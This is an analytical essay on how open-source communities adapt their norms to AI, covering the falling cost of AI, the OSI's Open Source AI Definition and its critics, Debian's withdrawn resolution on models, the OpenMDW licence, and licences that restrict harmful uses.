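In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They found the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

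If the cost falls by a factor of 13 each year, over a lag of *L* years it falls by a factor of 13 to the power of *L*. At that rate it halves about every 14 weeks.

Other measures give very different speeds. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores. Prices fell by only about 10 percent a year under the method that statistical agencies use for software, which tracks the price of the same product over time. After an adjustment for quality, they fell by about half (0.73 log points). The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models generate much more text for each task.

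| Adaptation lag | Fall in cost at 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye) | Fall in quality-adjusted price (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 days | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 7 months | 4.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2 years | 169-fold | 4.3-fold |

The first row is close to the longest normal timetable for a Debian general resolution, and the second matches the time between Debian's guidelines and the Open Source Definition. The OSI spent about two years drafting its definition of open-source AI.

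The 169-fold figure is an average that may fit few cases. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls 75-fold a year when models first reach a level of performance, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The cost of a new capability would therefore probably fall more than 169-fold over two years. The cost of one that is already two years old would fall only about 22-fold over the next two, even at a steady 4.7-fold a year.

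The best models are also improving rapidly on benchmarks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, on which the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without the newer reasoning methods gained 6 points a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now stop challenging models within months.

None of these figures measures risk. A model's price affects risk only where it holds people back. Someone who sends a careless AI-written patch to a project hardly cares whether it cost 30 cents or a fraction of a cent. An attacker who wants to search thousands of projects for flaws cares much more, but lower prices help defenders too. The cost of reaching a fixed score also does not show when a model first does something no earlier model could, which is often when a new problem appears.

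High scores do not guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test from November 2026 in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two led its capabilities index.

For setting a deadline, it is more useful to know how long only a few people have access to a capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. If a problem becomes serious once anyone can run a model with that capability at home, a community that starts work when the capability first appears has at most about a year to respond. A seven-month response would meet that deadline, unlike one that took two years. The deadline is earlier if people with larger computers can cause the harm before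 then.

### How often projects revise their written rules

Famous episodes from the history of GNU and Debian may not be typical, so a large sample of ordinary projects is a useful check. *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects* (Noori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 710 GitHub projects that keep a file of governance rules beside their code. Each file's version history records every edit. The edits in the sample run from May 2013 to May 2022, before AI tools for managing projects became common.

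The researchers compared the earliest and latest versions of the file for 637 of the projects. More than half had made no lasting revision after the day they first wrote their rules down, so the median gap between the two versions was zero days. The other 279 projects, or 43.8 percent, had changed the file on a later day, and the longest gap was just over seven years.

The researchers used software to break each rule into parts. In the sentence "The technical committee must ratify the development roadmap", the committee is the role, "ratify" is the action and "must" shows how binding the rule is. They then grouped similar roles and actions. To check the manual part of this work, two of them sorted the same 50 actions and agreed on 82 percent. They also report 0.92 for Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. One of these figures must be wrong, since kappa cannot be higher than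 the raw agreement.

The average number of distinct roles rose from 3.46 to 3.95 in 244 projects, and the average number of distinct actions rose from 3.86 to 4.46 in 266 projects. Later files tend to be longer, so the researchers also compared equal numbers of rules from each version. In that comparison, both increases shrank to about 0.2.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a file spreads its rules over different roles. It is calculated as *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of rules about each role, so it is zero if all the rules concern one role and rises as they spread out. Entropy rose from 1.775 to 1.866 for roles and, in a similar calculation, from 1.905 to 1.979 for actions. The mix of words such as "may", "should" and "must" barely changed. Most files changed very little and a few changed a lot, which fits occasional bursts better than steady revision.

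Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, analysed the same 637 projects, so their results are not independent confirmation. They sorted the roles into 20 categories and the actions into seven. Oversight bodies rose from 1.55 to 2.70 percent of the roles mentioned, while mentions of "the project" as a whole fell from 5.52 to 3.81 percent. The other role categories changed no more than sampling error could explain, and with 20 categories, chance alone would produce about one change larger than that. None of the action categories changed measurably. The paper's text describes some larger shifts, such as a fall of 3.9 percentage points in actions that assign authority, but its tables show a fall of 0.17 points.

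The researchers conclude that communities add to their first constitution rather than rewrite it. They also found that words of permission outnumbered words of prohibition by about 40 to one. On this evidence, a project that responds to AI would more naturally add a role or a procedure than a ban.

Neither paper measures how long projects take to adapt, because neither records when a problem arose. Maintainers who didn't change their file may have neglected a problem, or they may not have had one. Some files were probably too new to need revision when the data ended. The researchers also warn that projects keep important rules elsewhere, such as in contribution guides and the settings of automated checks.

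### An unenforceable rule and a slow refusal

Suppose a project notices a flood of AI-written code and votes to ban it within 36 days, but its reviewers cannot distinguish it from other code. Recognition, decision and spread were all quick, but if contributors carry on as before, the last interval never ends and the project has not adapted.

Contributors may still change their behavior, though, since a norm can work without enforcement. If the ban halves the time that reviewers spend on bad submissions, it has dealt with half the harm. The measure of effectiveness should therefore be the reduction in harm, which a project can estimate by comparing review hours before and after the vote. An attacker who doesn't care what the community thinks will ignore the ban, so the project still has no working norm against that harm. A limit on how many proposals a newcomer may have open would be easier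 to enforce, because the server can count them.

Suppose a community debates for two years whether to add an AI clause to its licence definition and decides against it, and later events show the clause would have done more harm than good. The old norm was in force throughout, so if it was enough to prevent the harm the clause was meant to address, the long debate did no damage apart from the uncertainty. Lyria Bennett Moses observes in the collection from Marchant and colleagues that rules tailored to one technology tend to assume a framework that proves temporary. A clause written for the chatbots of 2023 might have fitted today's AI agents badly.

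This reasoning could excuse any delay, so refusing to change a norm should count as a success only if the old norm did prevent the harm in time. Even then, a community that ignored the question and was lucky has shown no ability to adapt. Written reasons help to distinguish a considered refusal from luck. For example, reviewers of MongoDB's licence recorded their objections, so anyone can compare them with what happened afterwards.

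A refusal is also usually easier to correct than a new licence term, because the community can agree to the change later, whereas copies that people have already received under a bad licence stay under it. But Croy's objection to Collingridge applies here too. Waiting is safe only if little harm occurs in the meantime, and the community has to estimate that harm in advance.

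## Openness: what counts as open source when the product is a trained model

The norm of openness requires anyone who calls a program open source to give users what they need to change it, which for software is the source code. The second criterion of the Open Source Definition (OSD) requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program, which rules out a compiled file that only a computer can read. Programmers rarely disagree about which files meet this requirement.

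People disagree about which part of a trained model is the preferred form for making changes, because the weights, the training code and the data could each count, depending on the change. A clinic that wants a model to answer patients in Portuguese can train the weights a little further on Portuguese text without seeing the original data. But if the clinic learns that some medical articles online were forged, it may want to check whether the model was trained on them and retrain it without them, which requires the data and the training code.

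According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer to what counts as open source for a trained model when the Open Source Initiative (OSI) took up the question. The OSI's answer is the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which its board approved in October 2024.

### What the definition requires

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) adopts four freedoms from free software: to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make these possible, the Open Source Initiative requires developers to supply code, parameters and what it calls data information.

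The developer must release all the code used to train and run the system, including the scripts that filtered the data. This is stricter than the rule for software, since the OSD doesn't require the compiler. The OSI argues that training code, unlike compilers, is not standardised, so nobody could fork a model without it.

The parameters, mainly the weights, must come under "OSI-approved terms", whereas the code needs an OSI-approved licence. The OSI chose the looser word "terms" because it does not yet know whether copyright covers weights, and a licence may turn out to be the wrong legal tool. A developer who offers "open source weights" instead of a system must still provide the same code and data information to qualify.

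The OSI's definition lets developers provide data information instead of the training data. They must describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The description must include where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. In its FAQ, the OSI sorts data into four classes and asks for more than the definition does.

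| Class of training data | Required by the OSI's answers | Required by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and pass it on | The data itself | A description, plus a listing of where to get it if it is public |
| Public: people can inspect it while it stays online | Full details of where to get it | A description and a listing of where to get it |
| Obtainable: a third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it | A description and a listing of where to get it |
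| Unshareable: patient records, for example | A detailed description | A complete description |

Suppose a company pays people to write a million sample conversations, owns all the rights and keeps the conversations secret. In its answers about the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), the OSI counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form, so the company would have to publish them. The definition itself seems to require only a complete description. FOSS Force, a news site, reported in November 2024 that the security writer Bruce Schneier had called the OSAID "terrible" because it allows secret training data. His complaint applies more to the definition than to the OSI's explanation of it.

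### Two years of drafting

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began its work on a definition of open source AI with podcasts and panels in 2022. It lists the first meeting on the definition itself in San Francisco in June 2023, a month before the workshop in Portland that Dardaman attended. The board wanted a text in time for its meeting in Raleigh, North Carolina, in October 2024. It also wanted the definition to have support from people who build AI, people who use it and people affected by it, and wanted some existing systems to meet it.

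More than 100 people from 27 countries took part in defining open source AI, including employees of Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla who joined in a personal capacity. The Open Source Initiative's *How was Open Source AI defined?* explains that four working groups each examined an AI system and voted on which components a user would need. The organisers then added up the votes for each component. Components with more than twice the mean number of votes were required, and those with fewer than half the mean were not.

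This is a strange way to find out what people need, because whether each component was required depended on the votes for all the others. If every volunteer had asked for every component, each would have scored μ and none would have been required. The OSI reports that the volunteers thought training code and data-processing code mattered more for modifying a system than the data did. The vote supports such a ranking, but it can't show that users could do without the data. Sam transcribed all 18 of the OSI's public town halls, and *The Missing Third Leg* argues from those transcripts that the process excluded training data by design.

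The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published five numbered drafts between February and August 2024, then release candidates in the autumn. In August, the OSI asked for enough information to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The final version dropped those words and added the itemised list of what a developer must disclose. The board received the text and a record of the objections on 27 October. The nine members present adopted the text without dissent, according to the minutes (Open Source Initiative, 2024), and the OSI announced it the next day.

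Some critics thought the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had defined open source AI too quickly. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, Kühn (2024) estimates that finding a reasonable standard will take at least a decade. He says the OSI had only a tiny sample of systems to examine and saw no point in a definition that none of them could meet, which favoured whatever the first companies were doing. He wanted the OSI to publish recommendations instead of a definition.

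Board members described the opposite pressure at a public session two days after the vote (Brockmeier 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). Tracy Hinds recalled people telling the board "we need this yesterday", and Sayeed Choudhury pointed to governments that were about to regulate "open-source AI" without defining it. In its account of the process, the OSI also says that more than two decades passed between Stallman's GNU Manifesto and the OSD, and that AI could not wait that long. The gap was actually about 13 years, since the manifesto dates from 1985.

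Kühn's point about the small sample is the strongest of these. Perens had a dozen years of licences to draw on, while the OSI had little comparable experience with models. Haste would matter less if the OSI could easily correct its mistakes. Choudhury called the definition stable but "not permanent", and his colleague Pamela Chestek expected its details to change. But Kühn predicts that once companies rely on version 1.0, the OSI will find it nearly impossible to tell them their models no longer qualify.

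### Whether a model can be open without its data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues for data information partly on legal grounds. Patients may let researchers train a model on their records without agreeing to have those records published. EU copyright law allows developers to train on some protected works but gives them no right to redistribute them. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that copyright differs between countries and that a very large dataset will always contain some protected material by accident. The OSI thinks a model should not lose its open-source status because someone later finds a copyrighted page in its training data.

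Critics can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. An application built on a proprietary library isn't open source, even if the programmer withholds the library only because she isn't allowed to publish it. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) reasons this way about models. FOSS Force quotes its position that nobody can call a machine learning application free unless all its training data is free too. According to slides for an FSF talk at FOSDEM, a conference in Brussels, users should also be able to retrain the model from scratch. In a 2026 post about licences that restrict use, the FSF's licensing manager again listed complete training inputs among the things users need, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

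The two sides differ over what the label is for. The OSI wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where it must compete with proprietary models trained on data that nobody can publish. It says that open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche if the definition required all the data. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, warned in the announcement by the Open Source Initiative (2024) that a "gold standard" that no model builder met could backfire. For the FSF, the label describes what users can do with what they have received, even when the developer has good reasons for holding something back.

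There is now less reason to worry that nobody would meet a stricter standard. By 2025, the OSI itself was praising the nonprofit AI2, whose OLMo models train entirely on open datasets, and EleutherAI's Common Pile, a large open collection of text. A strict definition would still have excluded medical models. As a compromise, *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper written with the OSI, proposes data trusts and cooperatives, which would let people use sensitive data under shared rules without publishing it.

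The critics assume that people aren't free to study or modify a model without its data. The Debian developer pabs (2025) argues in *Back to basics* that equality requires free software to give later recipients much the same access to a work as its author had, and that a model without its data can't do this. The OSI replies that its requirements still let others fork a model by rebuilding the training set from the description and leaving out what they can't get.

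The clinic can adapt the model to Portuguese without the original data, so the critics' premise is too strong if taken literally. But the clinic cannot check the developer's description against that data, or find out whether the data included the forged articles. It is much freer to modify the model than to study it, much like someone who patches a compiled program.

Some defenders of the OSAID think access to the full training data would make little practical difference. Thierry Carrez of the OSI's board said that if only a handful of companies and governments can afford to rebuild models, rebuilding is not a practical goal. Readers who commented on Brockmeier's report replied that people can already rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that few people could compile programs when free software began. Searching a dataset for a forged article also costs far less than retraining a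 model on it, so the data would help people who can't afford to rebuild the model.

Other critics would prefer to have no definition of open-source AI. The analyst Stephen O'Grady argued in RedMonk's *The Narrows Bridge*, written while the OSI was still drafting its definition, that AI differs too much from software for the term "open source" to cover it and that the industry should pick a new name. He expected any compromise on data to need long explanations, while critics could make their case in a headline. Tom Callaway of Amazon Web Services said that the resulting definition "damages every established understanding" of open source, as quoted in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024).

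A year after the release, FOSS Force found that Bruce Perens and Amanda Brock, who runs the advocacy group OpenUK, had not changed their minds. Brock would define openness separately for software, data and weights, under the existing rules for each. Perens thinks the original OSD is easy to apply to AI. His main objection was that users of a model that remembers conversations become contributors and would have to let the developer publish what they said. That applies only if the developer trains on the conversations or ships them with the model, not if a downloaded model stores chats on the user's own computer.

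### Debian's withdrawn resolution

While the OSI was working out a definition of open source AI, Debian had to decide which files it could ship. Its main archive holds only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). Years earlier, Debian developer Mo Zhou had drafted an unofficial machine learning policy, which used the name "ToxicCandy" for models released under an open licence with their training data hidden. In October 2024, he wrote in the thread *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* that his view had mostly stayed the same for six years, so he had recognised the problem around 2018, long before the OSI took it up.

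Mo Zhou proposed a Debian general resolution declaring that models released without their original training data or training program do not comply with the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), which would keep them out of Debian's main archive. Debian lists eight seconders for the proposal, and the discussion period began on 21 April 2025. According to a background note to the proposal, such models might still meet the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

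The proposal's short text left large questions open, several of which geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, collected in a comment on the news site LWN. Stefano Zacchiroli had asked whether Debian would keep huge training sets inside its source packages, on a separate server or on other people's sites. Ian Jackson, who had led the drafting of Debian's constitution, thought the proposal obviously required the data itself to be in the main archive, and therefore under a free licence. On that reading, a model trained on public web pages would fail even if its developer published a complete list of them, since most web pages carry no free licence. Another developer, Thorsten Glaser, drafted a rival text that treated a model's output as a derivative of its training data.

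In May, Mo Zhou withdrew the proposal, writing that the community was "underprepared to vote on this". Allbery (2025), in *withdrawing Proposal A*, agreed and blamed nobody. He wrote that people don't really engage until someone proposes a resolution, and that the developers, himself included, had realised only then how little they had thought the issue through.

Debian's adaptation lag arose because the project stalled between recognition and decision, not because of its voting procedure. One developer had seen the problem for about six years, but most of his colleagues began to think about it only in the spring of 2025. Withdrawing the resolution was probably wise, because passing it would have bound developers to a text that they read in different ways. But the withdrawal left Debian without a project-wide rule. The August 2026 vote on language models dealt with contributors' use of AI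 and did not supply one.

### The Linux Foundation's licence and the OSI's approval

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework instead grades openness. It lists the components of a model and sorts releases into three tiers by how many the developer provides. The OSI borrowed the list of components for its own working groups but rejects grades. Maffulli compared open source to a gate, which a system either passes or does not.

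According to the Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge*, the foundation wrote OpenMDW as a single licence because researchers who wanted to use the framework struggled to choose a separate licence for each part of a release. OpenMDW lets people do anything with the weights, code, data and documents they receive, provided they keep the licence and notices with any copies. They lose these rights if they sue claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright. The licence puts no conditions on the model's outputs.

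OpenMDW does not require a developer to release every component of a model, as LexBlog points out. A company can release only the weights under this licence, which makes them easy to use lawfully but does not meet the OSAID. The licence governs what people may do with the files they receive, while the OSAID also requires the developer to provide certain files. A developer can satisfy both by releasing those files under OpenMDW.

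The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) and the Open Source Definition (OSD) conflict over who approves the terms. In *Open Source When We Say So*, Mitchell points out that the OSAID requires "OSI-approved" terms rather than just open ones. The OSD never mentions the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has long declined to approve some licences that met the OSD because they duplicated others. Mitchell, a lawyer, objects that OSI approval, which used to recognise that a licence was open, is what makes it open under the OSAID. A developer could therefore release data, code and weights under a new licence that lets anyone do anything, and the release still wouldn't qualify until the OSI approved the licence.

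He guessed that the phrase might have been added without anyone noticing. The August 2024 draft had required data information to be released under licences "that comply with the Open Source Definition", so the approval requirement was added in the last weeks of drafting, at least for data information.

The Linux Foundation released the first version of the OpenMDW licence in May 2025 and described it as open source. Winslow's reply in *OpenMDW license* quotes the developer Brian Behlendorf, who noticed a month after the release that nobody had submitted the licence to the OSI. The foundation did not apply for OSI approval until 13 August 2026, when it submitted version 1.1. During those 15 months, a whole model published under OpenMDW alone would have failed the OSAID because the OSI had not approved the licence, whatever its terms allowed.

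The review then turned to whether AI licences should have their own test. McCoy Smith, quoted in *For Approval* (Fontana, 2026), said that the OSI judges them against both the OSD and the OSAID and has no looser standard. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, worried that the OSI might create a looser standard. He argued that because OpenMDW also covers ordinary software, a weaker test for "AI licenses" could let a weak software licence through. Open Source For You reported that the OpenMDW application was still awaiting a decision that August.

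### Which models qualify

Volunteers tested the Open Source AI Definition on real models before the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approved it. Five passed: EleutherAI's Pythia, AI2's OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different legal terms. Grok, Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The OSI calls these results a learning exercise. It reviews legal documents but does not certify individual models, so any developer can declare that its own model complies.

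The five models that passed had been open before the OSAID existed, so they can't show that it changed anyone's behaviour. The OSI's 2025 report has better examples of decisions that might show such a change. IBM and the Chinese company DeepSeek were releasing more of the training code and infrastructure for their Granite and R1 models, and several governments were paying for open-source models. Yet the report doesn't link any of these decisions to the OSAID, and it concedes that many people still say "open source AI" when they mean only open weights. *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025), a talk by a Linux Foundation researcher that September, reported that developers released few components beyond the weights.

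Writers on open source call false claims of this kind openwashing. Companies gain more from such claims now that the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from its duties. The OSI has no trademark to enforce, so it relies mostly on what Chestek called communal shaming. That has worked on some companies. O'Grady credits Google with saying plainly, while the OSAID was still a draft, that its Gemma models were open but not open source. Meta kept calling Llama open source, though. O'Grady saw no reason a company that had ignored the old definition would follow a new one, and Perens told FOSS Force a year later that most AI vendors had not accepted the OSI's authority.

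Licences have changed more than data practices. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) lists 19 NVIDIA models under OpenMDW 1.1 by August 2026, and six that Arcee AI had moved to it. The licence gives people who download these models clear rights to change and share them. This change is mainly due to the licence itself, which was free, ready-made like the GPL, and revised with help from company lawyers. Companies could adopt it without publishing a dataset.

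If the problem began with Llama 2 in July 2023, the OSI took 15 months to recognise it and reach a decision, which is quick for a norm shared by so many people. More than two years later, the last two intervals in the lag have not ended, because the largest developers have not adopted the definition and still misuse the term.

### Revising the definition

Governments have since adopted some of the OSI's vocabulary. On 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers approved a "Vision on AI openness", which the OSI had helped them prepare over three months. In it, the ministers note that the meaning of open-source AI "remains contested". According to a summary by the Hacker News user jomaris, the document uses "Weights Available" for models under proprietary terms and "Open Weights" for models under an open-source licence. Its criteria for open-source AI broadly follow the OSAID, but they excuse a developer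 from publishing training data only where publication is legally or technically impossible.

That condition would close the gap in the OSAID. The company with a million secret conversations could lawfully publish them, so it would have to publish them or give up the label. The stricter standard also counts partly against Kühn's prediction, since the OSI helped write it 19 months after its own. But the ministers only encouraged people to use the terms carefully, and no company loses anything by ignoring that advice. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* adds that the G7 rejected a simple split between open and closed, which is hard to reconcile with Maffulli's gate.

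The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invited people from universities, companies, governments and the open-source community to discuss the effects and future of the OSAID, in Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October. The Raleigh meeting lasted most of a day, and the OSI asked guests not to share the invitation, to keep the group small and expert. When the OSI reported on the first salon on 10 November, its website still listed version 1.0 as the definition.

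The salons follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Company lawyers may speak more frankly as a result, but outsiders will find it harder to trace the origins of any change to the data requirement, the way Sam did with the 2024 recordings.

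## Neutrality about use: whether a licence may forbid harmful purposes

The Open Source AI Definition specifies which parts of a system developers must share and lets people use them for any purpose. This freedom comes from an older norm, use neutrality, which forbids open-source licences from excluding any person, group or purpose. Unlike the rules about source code, this norm is easy to apply to models, because a licence that bans some use violates it whether the licence covers a compiler or model weights. But people disagree about whether the norm is still a good one, and Dardaman asked whether the community should revisit it.

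Clause 5 of the OSD forbids a licence to discriminate against any person or group. Clause 6 forbids it to stop anyone from using the program in "a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that clause 6 was mainly meant to stop licensors from shutting out commercial users. A licence may not include even the restrictions in export laws, though it may remind people that those laws exist.

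The FSF's version of neutrality about use is freedom 0, the freedom to run a program as you wish. Stallman points out in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that this freedom does not put anyone above the law. Prosecutors can still charge someone who uses a free program to commit fraud.

### The reasons for neutrality

In *The Open Source Definition*, Perens describes an electronic design program that the University of California, Berkeley, released under a licence barring the South African police from using it. He calls the ban laudable during apartheid. But in 1999, after apartheid had ended, people who had built on the program still had to attach the ban to their own versions.

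Restrictions also accumulate when people combine programs. Stallman imagines an operating system in which one component may not be used to process meat and another may be used to process any vegetable except spinach. Before each task, users would have to check the licences of hundreds of components. If the licence of each of *n* components bans a share *p* of all purposes, and the bans are unrelated, the share of purposes that remains is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 components and a *p* of 1 percent, only about 5 percent of purposes remain. If all 300 licences ban the same 1 percent, 99 percent remain, so the argument is much weaker when licensors agree on what to forbid.

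People often disagree about which purposes are harmful. Perens wants an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group to be equally free to use a program, and he leaves the argument between them to Congress. Stallman mentions a licence, proposed by the animal-rights group PETA, that would have forbidden using software to cause pain to animals with a spinal column. He supports medical experiments on animals, so he would have disagreed with that restriction.

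Stallman also doubts that restrictions would stop the worst users. A licensor would have to enforce a ban on torture in court, and US courts have dismissed torture victims' suits because the government said their treatment was a national security secret. This argument is good for governments but weaker for ordinary companies, which a licensor can sue and which usually want to avoid that. Even then, the licensor might lose, because copyright mainly controls copying, and Stallman thinks that conditions on use extend it dangerously.

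### The 40,000 molecules

Dardaman's hard example comes from an experiment that Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. An arms-control conference in Switzerland had invited a small drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how people could misuse AI in its field. To prepare, the company tested whether its drug-discovery software could propose poisons. Within six hours the software had proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic.

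King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) makes clear that the company proposed the molecules on purpose and that nobody made any of them. Dardaman's *Defining Open* is therefore inaccurate in describing this as AIs that "accidentally print 40,000 chemical war agents". A proposed molecule is a structure in a computer file with a predicted property, and the prediction may be wrong. To have a weapon, someone would also have to make the substance in quantity and deliver it to victims.

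Urbina and colleagues still worry, partly because they think few checks would stop a customer from ordering a dangerous substance from a chemical supplier. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the fear unreasonable because the world already has more than enough chemical agents. That reduces the additional danger from AI but doesn't show there is none.

The experiment is a poor argument against clause 6. The company was using its own technology, so it needed no licence. A stranger who downloaded an open model to make a chemical weapon would already be committing a crime with far heavier penalties than a copyright suit. King's College London lists five recommendations from the study, and none of them is a licence restriction. They include offering models through an online interface that the developer controls, and a hotline for reporting people who are developing toxic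 molecules. Licence restrictions are more likely to matter for legal but harmful uses by organisations that can be identified and take legal advice.

### Attempts to restrict use

Programmers tried to restrict use long before AI models became common. Douglas Crockford released software for JSON, a text format for exchanging data, under a permissive licence with one extra sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." SPDX's *JSON License* reproduces the text, which carries a 2002 copyright notice. Only the copyright owner could enforce this condition, and there is no known lawsuit over it.

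The code spread into many other programs, and Linux distributions kept finding it in their packages. In January 2009 a reviewer for Fedora, a community version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, wrote that the project could not possibly abide by the restriction. According to Red Hat's *Review Request*, Fedora had already asked the owner to change "shall" to "should", which would have made the sentence a suggestion, and he had refused. The FSF also considers the licence nonfree, as Ortolo (2012) told other Debian developers in *Third party code license issue*. Debian's *license-problem-json-evil* documents that the project's automatic package checker now reports the sentence as an error.

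The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, had allowed the JSON licence for about eight years. In November 2016, Jagielski announced in *JSON License and Apache Projects* (2016) that the foundation had banned it, even though users had raised no real outcry. Black Duck, which sells licence-checking tools, quotes Apache's later objection that such restrictions on use are subjective and have "no arbiter".

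As far as anyone knows, the sentence never stopped an evil user. It took up the time of volunteers who meant no harm and who treated legal terms seriously, even ones that many people regarded as a joke. But the episode also shows that careful organisations respond to restrictions on use, which is what people who write such licences rely on.

The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke tried to make the standard less subjective with her Hippocratic License (2019), which forbids uses that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A court would at least have a text to apply, though the declaration is broad and governments disagree about what it requires. No court is known to have ruled on the licence, and very few models in the large collections use it.

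Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) list forbidden uses, such as surveillance and crime prediction, according to Slashdot. BigScience, the research collaboration that built the BLOOM language model, published one called OpenRAIL-M in 2022. People who pass the model on must also pass on the restrictions, as copyleft requires people to pass on freedoms. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, compares OpenRAIL-M to the early GPL, when a licence for one program became a form that anyone could reuse. He also wonders whether the developers want to fight abuse or only to avoid feeling bad about enabling it.

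Some of RAIL's supporters built a website that generates these licences from ten required clauses and 15 optional ones. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. They most often chose clauses against deception, lawbreaking and malware, and least often chose those about death and bodily harm, which are closest to Dardaman's worry. The researchers suggest that such harm is harder to imagine from a model that writes text.

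Companies have attached similar rules to their own open-weight models. Meta's policy for Llama forbids using it for harassment. In 2025, Google's terms for Gemma prohibited sexually explicit content and required anyone who passed on a modified Gemma to include a copy of the agreement. Meta and Google can enforce these terms themselves, but McDuff and colleagues note that nobody has tested such clauses in court. If copyright does not cover weights, a company would have to rely on contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who got a copy from a friend may not have.

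### How many models carry restrictions

McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. Of these, 12.1 percent had a licence that restricted use, and 61.5 percent had an ordinary open-source licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a count from about the same time, with 19.0 percent for licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use, and 62.8 percent for permissive licences. The two teams must have sorted the restrictive licences differently, so the true share of licensed models with use restrictions is uncertain, but it is clearly a minority.

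The share of models with use restrictions may also be shrinking. McDuff and colleagues cite earlier work in which it rose from almost nothing in mid-2022 to over 20 percent within 18 months. If both studies counted the same way, the share has since fallen, even though more models carry restrictions than before.

Individual developers have both dropped and reintroduced restrictions on use. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such terms. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, began with a restrictive licence, switched to an open-source one and then went back. OpenAI chose the permissive Apache licence for its gpt-oss models in August 2025 (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025).

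### Whether the restrictions survive

A restriction can only influence people who know about it. Someone who modifies a model and shares the result chooses a licence label for the new version, and someone who builds an application on it chooses a label for the application. Researchers have compared the labels at each step.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 320,065 links between a model on Hugging Face and a version derived from it, and found that the licence changed in 15 percent of them. When it changed, it usually became less restrictive, and Gemma's terms were most often replaced by an Apache or MIT licence. The 15 percent rate is weak evidence of how often restrictive licences change, because most models have permissive licences, which people have less reason to change.

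*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each from a training dataset to a model to an application on GitHub. Where every link in the chain had a recognisable licence, 55.8 percent of the machine-learning licences on datasets reappeared on the model, but only 4.2 percent of those on models reappeared on the application. For example, 314 of 321 applications that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, dropped its licence category.

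| Step | What the researchers looked for | Share that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Model to modified model (Laufer and colleagues) | The same licence, of any kind | 85% |
| Dataset to model (Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026) | A machine-learning licence | 55.8% |
| Model to application (Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026) | A machine-learning licence | 4.2% |
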